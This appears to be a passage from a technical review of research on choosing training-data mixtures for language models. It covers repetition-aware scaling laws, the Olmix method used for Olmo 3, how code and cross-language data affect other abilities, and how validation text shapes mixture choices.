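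The researchers fitted a version of the law for a single model size to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second half. The table shows the share of the variation in loss that the predictions explained, giving more weight to runs with high repetition.

| Law | German | Mathematics | High-quality web text | Wikipedia and scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition-aware | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
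| Same law, counting repeated tokens as new | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Extrapolating to a larger model was harder. When Sedova and colleagues predicted the largest model from the smaller ones, the repetition-aware law explained 65% of the variation for German and 73% for mathematics, compared with 59% and 71% for the law without repetition.

They also calculated how many tokens a developer would waste by using each law's mixture instead of the best one. The median was 26% for the repetition-aware law and 88% for the law without repetition. In the worst tenth of cases, the repetition-aware law's mixture still wasted at least 76%. Because D_eff always grows with D, the repetition-aware law predicts that the loss keeps falling at a fixed share, but in the experiments the loss rose again once the model had repeated the scarce text too often.

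For two scarce domains, the researchers used the two-domain law to choose a repetition rate separately for each, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers. Combining these rates gave a better mixture than the best one they found by trying mixtures in which the two domains' shares were proportional to the sizes of their datasets. The exact rate mattered little, since a wide range of rates did as well as the best rate would have if the model had been trained with 10% less computation.

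Sometimes a developer can also enlarge the scarce domain by accepting lower-quality data. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and compared the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the top 5% gave the lowest loss. Beyond that the top 10% did better because its pages were repeated fewer times, so a short test would have favoured too strict a filter for a longer run. At 30 billion tokens the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

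### The best repetition rate depends on model size

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) studied what happens when only the model gets bigger. The scarce domain stayed at 80% of the mixture and 100 million tokens in size, so 16 passes over that data took twice as many training tokens as 8. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model of 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 for a model of 80 million. At 520 million parameters, the loss was 0.52 higher with 16 passes than with 8. The result was the same for all twelve pairs of runs.

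Their explanation is that additional passes both help and harm, and that the harm grows faster with model size. The ranking of two repetition rates can then reverse as the model grows, but only once. This agrees with the finding that larger models overfit sooner. However, the explanation applies to models that train on the same number of tokens. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study that gave larger models proportionally more tokens and found that the best repetition rate rose slightly with model size.

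Wang and Kanamori use small models to choose three candidate rates, rather than predict the exact best one, and train the large model with each. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measure how far each rate's loss is above the lowest, then extrapolate that gap linearly in the logarithm of model size. They fixed the candidates before training the large models. On PubMed and on a collection of court decisions, the three candidates included the best of seven rates at both 200 and 520 million parameters. At 520 million, the best candidate's loss was 0.85 lower on PubMed and 2.49 lower on the court decisions than the loss of the rate that was best at 80 million.

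These losses from choosing badly are far larger than the 0.12 in perplexity that separated AutoScale's two mixtures. An 80% share of scarce text is an extreme mixture, and a large model can memorise 100 million tokens. A wrong choice does much less harm when no domain's text repeats or when the scarce domain's share is small, and laws that include model size may then be enough. The additive and joint laws predicted losses for models larger than those used to fit them. The mixtures predicted by the law in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* beat equal shares and the mixtures from earlier laws. However, none of these laws accounts for repetition.

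### Sensitivity to training settings

Training settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate can also make a small run misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* shows that small changes to these settings can reverse which data recipe looks better. Researchers usually train every recipe with the same settings so that any difference comes from the data, but a recipe may then lose only because those settings suit the other recipe better.

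The DataDecide experiments used the same settings for every recipe at a given size, so their 80% accuracy may partly reflect this effect. Zhou and colleagues instead tried several learning rates and mixtures, which makes the comparison fairer but takes more runs.

When data is scarce, the mixture can matter more than the training settings. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compared adding text in a second language with tuning the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Mixing improved validation loss as much as having 2 to 3 times as much unique text in the scarce language, and improved benchmark accuracy as much as having 2 to 13 times as much. The gap between the two measures widened as models grew, so a developer who compares small runs by loss alone may underestimate how much a large model would gain from the second language.

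## How do developers set mixtures for large language models?

Small training runs can mislead, but developers still depend on them. Olmix, the framework that the Allen Institute for AI used in building Olmo 3, makes their use more systematic. Like RegMix and the exponential law, it fits a formula to the results of small runs and picks the mixture that the formula predicts will perform best. Those earlier methods used very different model sizes, numbers of runs and formulas. Chen and colleagues compared these options, mostly by dividing web text into 24 topics and training billion-parameter models on the mixtures that each option produced.

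### Setting up the search

To find out how small a proxy can be, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for proxies with one million. They chose a 30-million-parameter proxy trained on 3 billion tokens, a run that fits on one graphics processor. They also found that the "one-million-parameter" model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters, which may be why its rankings held up at larger scale.

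The number of runs needed again grew in proportion to K, the number of domains. Chen and colleagues tested 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, using between one and five times K + 1 runs for each. The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on K, and it was close to zero at three times K + 1 or more. For 24 domains, three times K + 1 is 75 runs.

Their regression fits the exponential law to the loss on each benchmark task's correct answers instead of the loss on each domain. With 25 runs, a version of BiMix predicted new mixtures best. With 75 or more, the exponential law did, while RegMix's decision trees still fitted poorly with 118. Earlier studies may therefore have disagreed about the best formula partly because they used different numbers of runs. The comparison did not include the additive law.

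Olmix also limits how often a run can repeat scarce data. With a limit of r passes over domain i's T_i tokens, its share must satisfy

h_i ≤ r × T_i / D

With at most four passes over the data and 6 trillion training tokens, Olmo 3's 137 billion tokens of code could make up no more than 9.1% of the mixture. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit, the share of web pages about software development rose and the share of literature fell, because literature had partly been a substitute for more useful text that was in short supply.

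The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice, because an optimiser tends to pick mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the natural mixture, 0.05 × Σ h_i ln(h_i / h_i^nat), where h_i^nat is domain i's natural share. The mixture chosen with this penalty had a higher predicted loss but a lower actual loss.

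The table shows three of their other comparisons. The figures are the average loss of billion-parameter models on benchmark answers, in bits per byte.

| Design choice | Option they recommend | Loss | Alternative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the trial mixtures | Natural mixture | 0.765 | A deliberately poor mixture | 0.797 |
| What each regression predicts | One task | 0.765 | The average over all tasks | 0.774 |
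| Where to apply the repetition limit | Final mixture only | 0.765 | Trial mixtures as well | 0.786 |

The smallest of these gaps is about 1%, so it is weak evidence. Separate regressions for each family of tasks fitted better than a single regression on the average, but the resulting mixture did slightly worse (0.777), which Chen and colleagues attributed to noise. Trial mixtures that left out some domains worked better for web topics, several of which add little, while including every domain worked better for sources that people had already selected.

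### Reusing an old mixture

Datasets change throughout a project, and repeating the search after every change takes a lot of compute. Olmix combines the unchanged domains into a single "virtual" domain, keeping their old proportions. Suppose the mixture is 50% web text, 30% papers and 20% code, and the developer adds a mathematics dataset. Olmix then searches over only two domains, the old mixture and mathematics. If the search gives them 80% and 20%, the new mixture is 40% web text, 24% papers, 16% code and 20% mathematics.

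Other changes work similarly:

- If the developer removes code, the remaining shares are rescaled to 62.5% and 37.5%, with no new runs.
- If the developer revises the code dataset, the search covers the revised code and a virtual domain of web text and papers.
- If the developer splits code into Python and other languages, the search covers those two and the virtual domain.

Chen and colleagues prove, assuming the exponential law holds, that the loss from this shortcut is limited by how far the old proportions are from the new optimum and by coupling, the degree to which the reused and recomputed domains affect the same tasks. For example, adding a code dataset to the web topics made the old share of software development pages wrong, because those pages help with the same programming tasks. Recomputing that topic's share along with the share of the new code removed much of the loss. Chen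 and colleagues call this partial reuse, but they have no automatic rule for which domains to recompute.

The test of reuse covered five successive changes that increased the number of domains from 24 to 64. The gain is the reduction in average loss on benchmark answers compared with the natural mixture.

| Method | Proxy runs in total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New search after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
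| New search with the fewest possible runs | 267 | 10.8% |
| Reuse of old proxy runs | 268 | 11.4% |
| Reuse of the old mixture | 216 | 11.6% |
| Partial reuse | 272 | 12.0% |

Reusing the mixture gave 95% of the full gain with 74% fewer runs, and partial reuse gave 98% with 67% fewer. A new search and partial reuse produced mixtures that performed almost equally well, though their contents differed considerably. For example, academic documents about transport made up 0.2% of the data in the mixture from the new search and 6.9% in the one from partial reuse.

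The repetition limit in this test assumed a run of a trillion tokens. At 6 trillion, roughly Olmo 3's training budget, the gain fell to 7% because scarce domains reached their limits at smaller shares of the mixture. For example, mathematical web pages made up 13.6% of the trillion-token mixture, exactly the limit of four passes. They made up only 2.6% of Olmo 3's mixture, but that already meant about four and a half passes.

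All 832 proxy runs together take less than 0.2% of the computation needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, measured as parameters times tokens. Reducing the computation for proxy runs therefore makes little difference next to the final run, though it matters more to teams that use larger proxies or change their data often.

### How the institute mixed Olmo 3

The institute applied this method in three rounds, as datasets became ready. It first optimised the 24 web topics and the shares of the main sources. Its own web collection was unfinished, so it used an older one and assumed the preferences would carry over. It then optimised the programming languages within code, which it fixed by hand at 25% of the trial data. Finally, it added the topics of the academic documents.

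According to *Olmo 3*, the new mixture of web topics lowered the loss of billion-parameter models on benchmark answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte. The loss rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, by no more than 0.035 on any of them. The mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics and software.

That preference partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, which here serves as the target weights w. In the Olmix study, 19 of the 52 tasks were programming tasks, and 17 of those used the same set of short problems translated into different languages. When the institute optimised for question answering, mathematics or code instead, the mixture changed to favour that ability.

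The evidence for these gains comes from the institute itself, though it has published its code and data. The tests used models with a billion parameters, while Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion. Chen and colleagues leave tests on larger models to future work, so nobody has yet shown how much the mixture improved the finished models.

### Dividing the data into domains

Grouping training data by source is easiest, but it leaves most of the data in one huge web domain. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic and by format, such as news article or tutorial. They used RegMix to choose a mixture of topics and formats, optimising for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings to passages).

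With billion-parameter models, the mixture raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%. When applied to FineWeb-Edu, a collection already filtered for educational value, it raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%. The seven benchmarks that did not guide the search also improved, by 3.2 and 1.6 points respectively. Filtering for quality and choosing topics and formats improve accuracy in partly separate ways.

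Olmo 3 used WebOrganizer's topics but not its formats. It divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, which made 480 groups. The search set each topic's share, and a separate rule set how often to repeat each quality level within a topic, up to seven times. In one example, the rule discards the worst 40% of pages and uses the best 5% seven times.

All these partitions follow human ideas of what belongs together. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such groupings match how the data affects a model. They computed the gradient of each training example and plotted the gradients in two dimensions. Early in training, examples from the same source formed separate clusters. Later the clusters merged, so a text's source was a poor guide to its effect on the model. This is suggestive, but a two-dimensional plot can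 hide differences that remain across millions of parameters.

DoGraph repeatedly regroups examples by their gradients during training, regardless of their source. It gives more weight to groups whose gradients agree with one another. Perplexity was lowest with eleven groups.

| Model size | Uniform weights | RegMix | DoGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 35.4% | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| 1.1 billion | 40.9% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
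| 3 billion | 41.5% | 42.2% | 43.1% |

The figures are average accuracy on nine benchmarks, with training text from SlimPajama for the smallest model and the Pile for the others. DoGraph beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 0.9 points. For the smallest model, that alternative weights individual examples by their loss and needs no domains. Its perplexity was 3.10, compared with 3.09 for DoGraph. Other studies report perplexities of about 16 on the same seven sources, even with larger models, so these perplexities must have been measured differently. The evidence for replacing human-defined domains with model-derived ones is therefore still weak.

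### Mixtures for mid-training

After pretraining, many developers add a shorter stage, called mid-training, on selected data. The mixture matters more in this stage because the data is chosen for quality and includes many small sources. Chen and colleagues write that many developers still adjust their mixtures by hand, and the institute did so for this stage of Olmo 3.

It tested each candidate dataset by continuing training on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion of web text, usually against a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics it compared 25 sources in 80 such tests. It then combined the promising datasets in five rounds of full-length trials. The final 100 billion tokens came from 24 sources:

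| Kind of data | Share |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% |
| Question answering | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions | 6.1% |
| Academic documents | 5.0% |

Six of the sources have shares of almost exactly 5% or 10%, so it looks like people chose the shares by judgement rather than with an optimiser. The tests show that a dataset helps, but not that its share is the best one.

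*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, by Li, Gu and Zhang, offers a formula for this stage. It treats both training and test data as blends of m hidden domains, where q_j is hidden domain j's share of the training data:

L(N, h) = C + G_1/(q_1^α_1 N^β_1) + ... + G_m/(q_m^α_m N^β_m)

C, the G_j and the exponents are fitted constants. Like Dai and Zheng's law, the formula assumes that domains compete for the model's capacity. If the loss on each hidden domain falls as a power a of the capacity it receives, the best division of capacity makes that loss fall roughly as q_j^(−a/(1+a)) N^(−a). With a = 1, doubling a domain's share cuts the loss on that domain by 29%, and doubling the model's size halves it.

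If every β_j were equal, N would scale all the terms alike, so the mixture with the lowest loss would be the same at every size. The derivation assumes the exponents are nearly equal, but they can differ in the fit. In the fitted law, larger models did best with more reference and textbook material and less mathematics and code.

A second formula converts losses on more than 200 validation sets into benchmark accuracy by applying an S-shaped curve to their weighted sum. Li, Gu and Zhang fitted it to 80 checkpoints, fewer than the number of weights, so the data alone cannot determine the weights. The formula still predicted accuracy well on 20 other checkpoints.

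They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few for each token. The models ranged from 590 million to 7 billion parameters, with 12 million to 150 million active per token. At each of six sizes, they trained models on a hand-chosen mixture of five domains and on ten variants that raised or lowered one domain's share by a fifth. They then predicted the best mixtures for a model with 55 billion parameters and 1.2 billion active, eight times as many active parameters as the largest model in the fit.

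Li, Gu and Zhang also compared ways of dividing the computation among model sizes. Their "hourglass" plan, which runs the most mixtures at the smallest and largest sizes and the fewest in between, gave the lowest prediction error. This makes sense for a formula that extrapolates in model size, because the effect of size is clearest in runs at the extremes.

The table gives the 55-billion-parameter model's weighted average benchmark score (from 0 to 1) for four sets of target weights.

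| How the mixture was chosen | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.496 | | | |
| On small models only | 0.514 | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.551 |
| Exponential law | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Better of the additive and joint laws | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.559 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 | 0.497 | 0.528 | 0.565 |

The capacity-aware law did best on every target, but its lead over the additive and joint laws was less than one percentage point. The hand-chosen mixture was the best of many recipes the researchers had tried on the large model itself. About 40% of the law's lead over that mixture came from one programming benchmark, HumanEval.

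Li, Gu and Zhang report that their method beat the other laws with less than half the computation, and that it found good mixtures with less computation than one full training run of the large model. The only evidence for this reduction comes from their own experiments. They used the hourglass plan for their law and an equal number of runs at each size for the others, so some of the reduction may come from the plan, which the other laws could also use.

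## How well does a text mixture carry over to tasks and text outside it?

Developers usually choose a mixture by its loss on text from the training domains or its results on a few benchmarks, but the finished model has to handle other text and tasks.

### A target outside the training data

The additive law predicts loss from the shares of the training domains, but researchers can measure that loss on any text. To choose the OpenHermes mixture for their seven-billion-parameter models, Shukor and colleagues measured the loss of every small run on OpenHermes, which no run trained on, and fitted the law to those losses. The table compares the resulting model with the three trained on other mixtures of the same SlimPajama domains. CORE is the median score over a collection of language tasks.

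| Mixture | Web text | Wikipedia | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes | 65% | 1% | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 |
| Best for the average training domain | 37% | 17% | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 29% | 14% | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| Natural | 79% | 4% | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 |

Low loss on the training domains did carry over to outside tasks, as the mixture with the lowest average loss on those domains beat both default mixtures on CORE. Loss on OpenHermes was a better guide, as the mixture chosen to minimise it had a higher loss on the training domains but the best scores on CORE, MMLU and BoolQ. With 1% Wikipedia, it scored five points higher on MMLU than the second mixture did with 17%.

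The four models differed mainly on MMLU and BoolQ, and were within three points of one another on the other six benchmarks. With only one model per mixture, the natural mixture's three-point lead on ARC-Challenge may be chance, but the twelve-point gap on MMLU is unlikely to be.

The method needs a sample of the target text, because researchers measure every small run's loss on it. It suits a developer who knows the target but has too little of it to train on. A developer who does not know what users will ask has to guess which text resembles their questions. Shukor and colleagues guessed that a small, high-quality dataset would be a good stand-in for benchmarks in general, and they tried no other dataset. The mixture's tiny share of Wikipedia was also an extrapolation, because the small runs kept every domain above a minimum share.

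### Estimating synergy from published models

Another way to predict results outside the mixture is to compare existing models, as Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis do in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*. They call it "data synergy" when a training domain helps with a benchmark more than its token count would suggest, or when two domains help more together than separately.

Their first-order law covers the effect of single domains. For benchmark i it is

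L_i(N, D, h) = E_i + A_i/N^(α_i) + (B_i/D^(β_i)) × (h_1 D)^(−γ_i1 h_1) × ... × (h_K D)^(−γ_iK h_K)

The coefficient γ_ij is positive if tokens from domain j lower the loss on benchmark i faster than the average token does, and negative if they lower it more slowly. For a fixed mixture, the data penalty falls as a power of D, with an exponent equal to β_i plus the average of the γ_ij weighted by each domain's share of the mixture. Suppose β_i is 0.3 and γ_ij is 0.2 for code and −0.1 for web text. Ten times as much data then cuts the penalty to 32% of its value with pure code, 45% with an even split and 63% with pure web text. In the additive law, the mixture doesn't change how fast the loss falls.

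The second-order law adds the effect of pairs. It replaces D in the factor D^(−β_i) with an effective number of tokens:

ln D_eff = ln D + the sum over pairs j, k of (γ_ij + γ_ik) σ_jk × min(ln(1 + h_j D), ln(1 + h_k D))

In practice they use a smooth approximation of the minimum. The coefficient σ_jk is the same for every benchmark, and its term disappears if either domain is missing. The bonus grows only logarithmically with the amount of data from the scarcer domain. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a domain with a 1% share brings 84% of the bonus it would bring at 50%. The pair term can therefore indicate that two domains belong together, but it is little help in choosing their proportions.

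Hamidieh and colleagues fitted both laws to 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, 30 of them from the DataDecide experiments. They sorted each model's training data into eight domains and used 11 benchmarks. More than half of the models solved no problems on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. For this and four other open-ended benchmarks, they used the loss on the correct answers instead of the score. They then converted all results to a common scale based on rank, so the size of a coefficient is hard to interpret on its own.

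On the programming test HumanEval, a law with only model size and token count explained 41% of the variation in models left out of the fit, while the first-order law explained 92%. On MBPP, another programming test, the figures were 20% and 88%. Over all the benchmarks, the median was 90.6% for the first-order law and 91.2% for the second-order law, so the pair terms added little. After the researchers added model size and token count to the exponential law, its median was similar, at 91.0%, but it explained 55% on its worst benchmark, compared with 87% for both synergy laws.

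For HumanEval, mathematics (1.34) and code (0.47) had the largest positive coefficients, while books (−0.90) and encyclopedia text (−0.69) had negative ones. The strongest positive interactions were between code and science (2.55) and between code and mathematics (2.40). Mathematics and books had the clearest negative interaction.

Mathematics appears to matter almost three times as much as code for writing Python, an odd result that the data may explain. Mathematics never makes up more than a few per cent of any of the 52 training sets, and the shares of the eight domains tend to move together. Two underlying directions, one of them mostly the share of code, account for 95% of the differences between mixtures. The models therefore offer roughly two independent comparisons for eight domains, too few for a regression to separate the domains' effects cleanly. The model families also differ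 in their training recipes. For these reasons, Hamidieh and colleagues describe the coefficients as associations. When they refitted the first-order law to the larger models alone, the 13 largest coefficients kept their signs, which suggests that the estimates are stable but not that they are causal.

As a more direct test, they trained small models on the mixtures the first-order law predicted would be best and worst for the benchmarks HumanEval, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following instructions). The figures are bits per byte on the correct answers, so lower is better.

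| Benchmark | Parameters | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six cases, but this is an easy test. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedia text, an order most people would have guessed. A mixture with equal shares of each domain is a harder comparison. The predicted best mixture beat it in five of the six cases, and the predicted worst was clearly worse than it in four.

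The experiment also does not test proportions. Under the first-order law, the best mixture for one benchmark puts as much weight as possible on the domain with the largest coefficient, so Hamidieh and colleagues set limits by hand, with a minimum of 2% per domain and a maximum of about 50%.

### What code does to other abilities

A cleaner way to measure a domain's effect is to train models that differ only in that domain's share of the training data. Researchers have done this most often with code. Many developers believed that code improves reasoning in general, and Meta raised the share of code from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3.

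Early evidence for this belief was weak. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than models trained on text alone. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The extra tokens could explain the gain.

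In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. The average score on 11 reasoning benchmarks was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% above the text-only model in relative terms. It fell little up to about 75% code, but at 100% it was 18.3% below the text-only model. On two tests of factual knowledge, every increase in code lowered the score, which was 3.4% below the text-only model at 25% code and 31% below at 75%. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code.

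A developer who cares only about facts would therefore use no code, one who cares about reasoning would use about a quarter code, and one who cares only about programming would use only code. The gain in reasoning is also small compared with the loss of knowledge at high shares of code.

Petty and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from code displacing text that the model needs, or from code interfering even when the model gets just as much text. They trained models of 374 million parameters, with five random seeds for each mixture. In one set of runs, code replaced web text within a fixed total of 132 billion tokens. In the other, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of web text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code.

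Code helped in both settings with tasks that have a formal structure, such as translating English sentences into logical formulas. Translation accuracy on sentence structures missing from the fine-tuning data rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code, according to a straight-line fit. Arithmetic also improved, though when code replaced text the gain peaked at 40% to 50% code.

More code also made models worse, in both settings, at turning active sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge and at recognising what a speaker implies. Where the amount of text stayed the same, the loss of text cannot explain this. Petty and colleagues suggest that the model loses some of its bias towards the patterns of natural language. Another explanation might be that these models are small, and code takes up capacity they would otherwise use for rare facts and phrases.

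Petty and colleagues then looked at all the non-programming tasks in BIG-bench, which has 204 varied tasks in total. More code widened the spread of results between tasks and raised results in the top quarter. Both effects were statistically significant, but the change in the average was not. They conclude that code is helpful on balance, but their evidence is stronger that it makes a model better at some tasks and worse at others.

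The order of the training data matters as well as its proportions. Aryabumi and colleagues compared two models that each trained on 400 billion tokens, about half of them code. The model trained on an even blend throughout scored 3.2% higher on reasoning than a text-only model. The model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes a similar comparison that continues training an existing model.

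| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, using Python | MATH, using Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion tokens of mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| The same, blended with 400 billion tokens of code | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| 400 billion tokens of code, then the mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

When the models worked in words, blending code with mathematics gave worse results than training on mathematics alone, but training on the code first gave better results. When the models could write Python to get the answer, the blend was best. The last two rows use exactly the same data, so a law that depends only on h would predict the same result for both. The large positive coefficient for code and mathematics in the synergy law also needs qualifying, because whether the pair helped depended on the order of training and on whether the models could use Python in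 the test.

The effect of code also depends on the kind of code. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of a code-only model's training data with verified Python exercises written by a program, reasoning scores rose by 9% and programming scores by 45%. Replacing 20% of the code with markup, such as web-page source, raised reasoning scores by 2.8% but lowered programming scores by 15.7%. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes models on altered code, for example with the comments shuffled or the program rewritten as pseudocode, to find out which properties of code help.

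All of these controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same trends at 2.8 billion parameters as at 470 million, but the trade-off between programming and natural language was larger in the bigger model.

### Transfer between languages

Languages make convenient domains for measuring transfer, because it is usually clear which language a text belongs to. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to find out how much one language helps with another. They compared a model trained on the target language alone with a model trained on equal parts of the target and a second language. The transfer score is

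(2d − d′) / d

where d is 42 billion tokens, the length of the single-language run, and d′ is the number of tokens that the two-language model needs to reach the same loss. If the second language has no effect, d′ is 84 billion, because only half of the tokens are in the target language, and the score is zero. If the two-language model gets there after 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5 and the second language interferes.

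Longpre and colleagues directly measured transfer between 80 pairs of languages, using models with two billion parameters, and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training signals. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Pairs with the same script transferred better, with an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A shared language family helped less. They infer that much of the transfer comes from shared word fragments.

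Transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. Across all language pairs, how much language A helps B was almost unrelated to how much B helps A (a correlation of −0.11), though French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian. A table of similarities between domains, such as the one Chameleon computes, is symmetric, so it cannot represent these differences.

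Their scaling law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ_1 S(D_1) + τ_2 S(D_2) + τ_3 S(D_3) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, and D_1 to D_3 are the tokens in the three languages that most often appear alongside it. D_other covers the rest. Each τ is the value of a token from another language relative to one from the target language, and S counts repeated tokens for less. The researchers tested the law on mixtures that they had left out of the fit:

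| Law | Variation explained on new mixtures |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 61% |
| Earlier law based on language families | 70% |
| One τ for all other languages | 66% |
| Separate τ for three languages | 82% |

The separate weights made a difference only when the mixture changed. In predictions for larger models, both versions explained 89% of the variation. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) combines the transfer from all the training languages into a single number for each mixture, and reports fits that explain at least 98.5% of the variation for English, French, German and Korean.

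Longpre and colleagues also measured the cost of covering more languages. With K languages in equal shares, the loss on each language is

L = E + A K^0.11/N^α + B K^(−0.04)/D_t^β

The first exponent is positive, so each added language makes a model of a given size slightly worse, as competition for capacity would predict. The second is negative, so each language needs slightly less data of its own as languages are added, which is a sign of transfer. To cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or 32% fewer tokens per language.

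In the two-language experiments, half of the training data was in the target language. The scores therefore measure how much a second language adds to a domain the training data already covers, not how well a model would do on a language missing from its data.

### From loss on covered text to outside benchmarks

When a developer chooses a mixture by its average validation loss, the result depends on the validation text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) varied the shares of code and fact-rich text in the training data. As the ratio of code to fact-rich text increased, loss rose steadily on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, two collections of web pages, and fell steadily on The Stack, a collection of code. A developer would therefore use as little code as possible if they relied on FineWeb, and as much as possible if they relied on The Stack.

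The validation text also affects the choice of model size. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. Roberts and colleagues found that larger models worked better for factual questions and more data worked better for programming, even when the two had equal shares of relevant training data. At their smallest compute budget, the best number of parameters differed by almost 50% between validation sets for some mixtures. At their three largest budgets, the difference still exceeded 10%. A developer who changes the mixture after choosing the model size may end up with the wrong size.

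Even a well-chosen validation loss does not reliably predict benchmark scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how pretraining loss relates to task performance. After the usual transformations, a straight line closely fitted the relationship in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. The curves plotted by Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that training data is one source of such changes. The relationship can still be useful if researchers know it for several datasets. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which studied six pretraining datasets and 11 tasks, found that combining results from several datasets predicted performance on a new one better than fitting a separate law to each.

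Loss on the correct benchmark answers is a closer proxy for the score than loss on general text, but an imperfect one. Among the models that Hamidieh and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between this loss and the score (−1 would be perfect) was −0.72 on IFEval, −0.54 on HumanEval and only −0.39 on MBPP. The correlation is weaker on programming partly because many small models solve no problems, so their scores stay at zero while their loss improves.

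Choosing a mixture for a particular benchmark avoids some of these problems but can make the model worse at other things. This was clearest in the code experiments, where the share that was best for programming destroyed most of the model's factual knowledge. Hamidieh and colleagues report each mixture's results only on the benchmark they chose it for, so it is unknown how much a mixture with 2% web text hurts performance on everything else.

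Tuning a mixture for a few benchmarks can also improve results on others. In the WebOrganizer experiments, the mixture chosen for two benchmarks also raised the average score on the other seven. One likely reason is that the researchers only changed the proportions of different kinds of web page, and the kinds that help on one general test tend to help on others. Code and encyclopedia text have less in common, so a large shift from one to the other is more likely to improve one ability and weaken another.

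## When image models handle unfamiliar styles, had their training data covered them?

Image models trained on web data do well on sketches, paintings and other renditions largely because the data contains millions of them. A model trained only on photographs loses about half of its accuracy on such pictures. Image styles are convenient for studying uncovered domains because a classifier can sort pictures by style, and researchers can then leave one style out of the training data.

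### CLIP and effective robustness

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains two networks together, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for captions. Training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other images' captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

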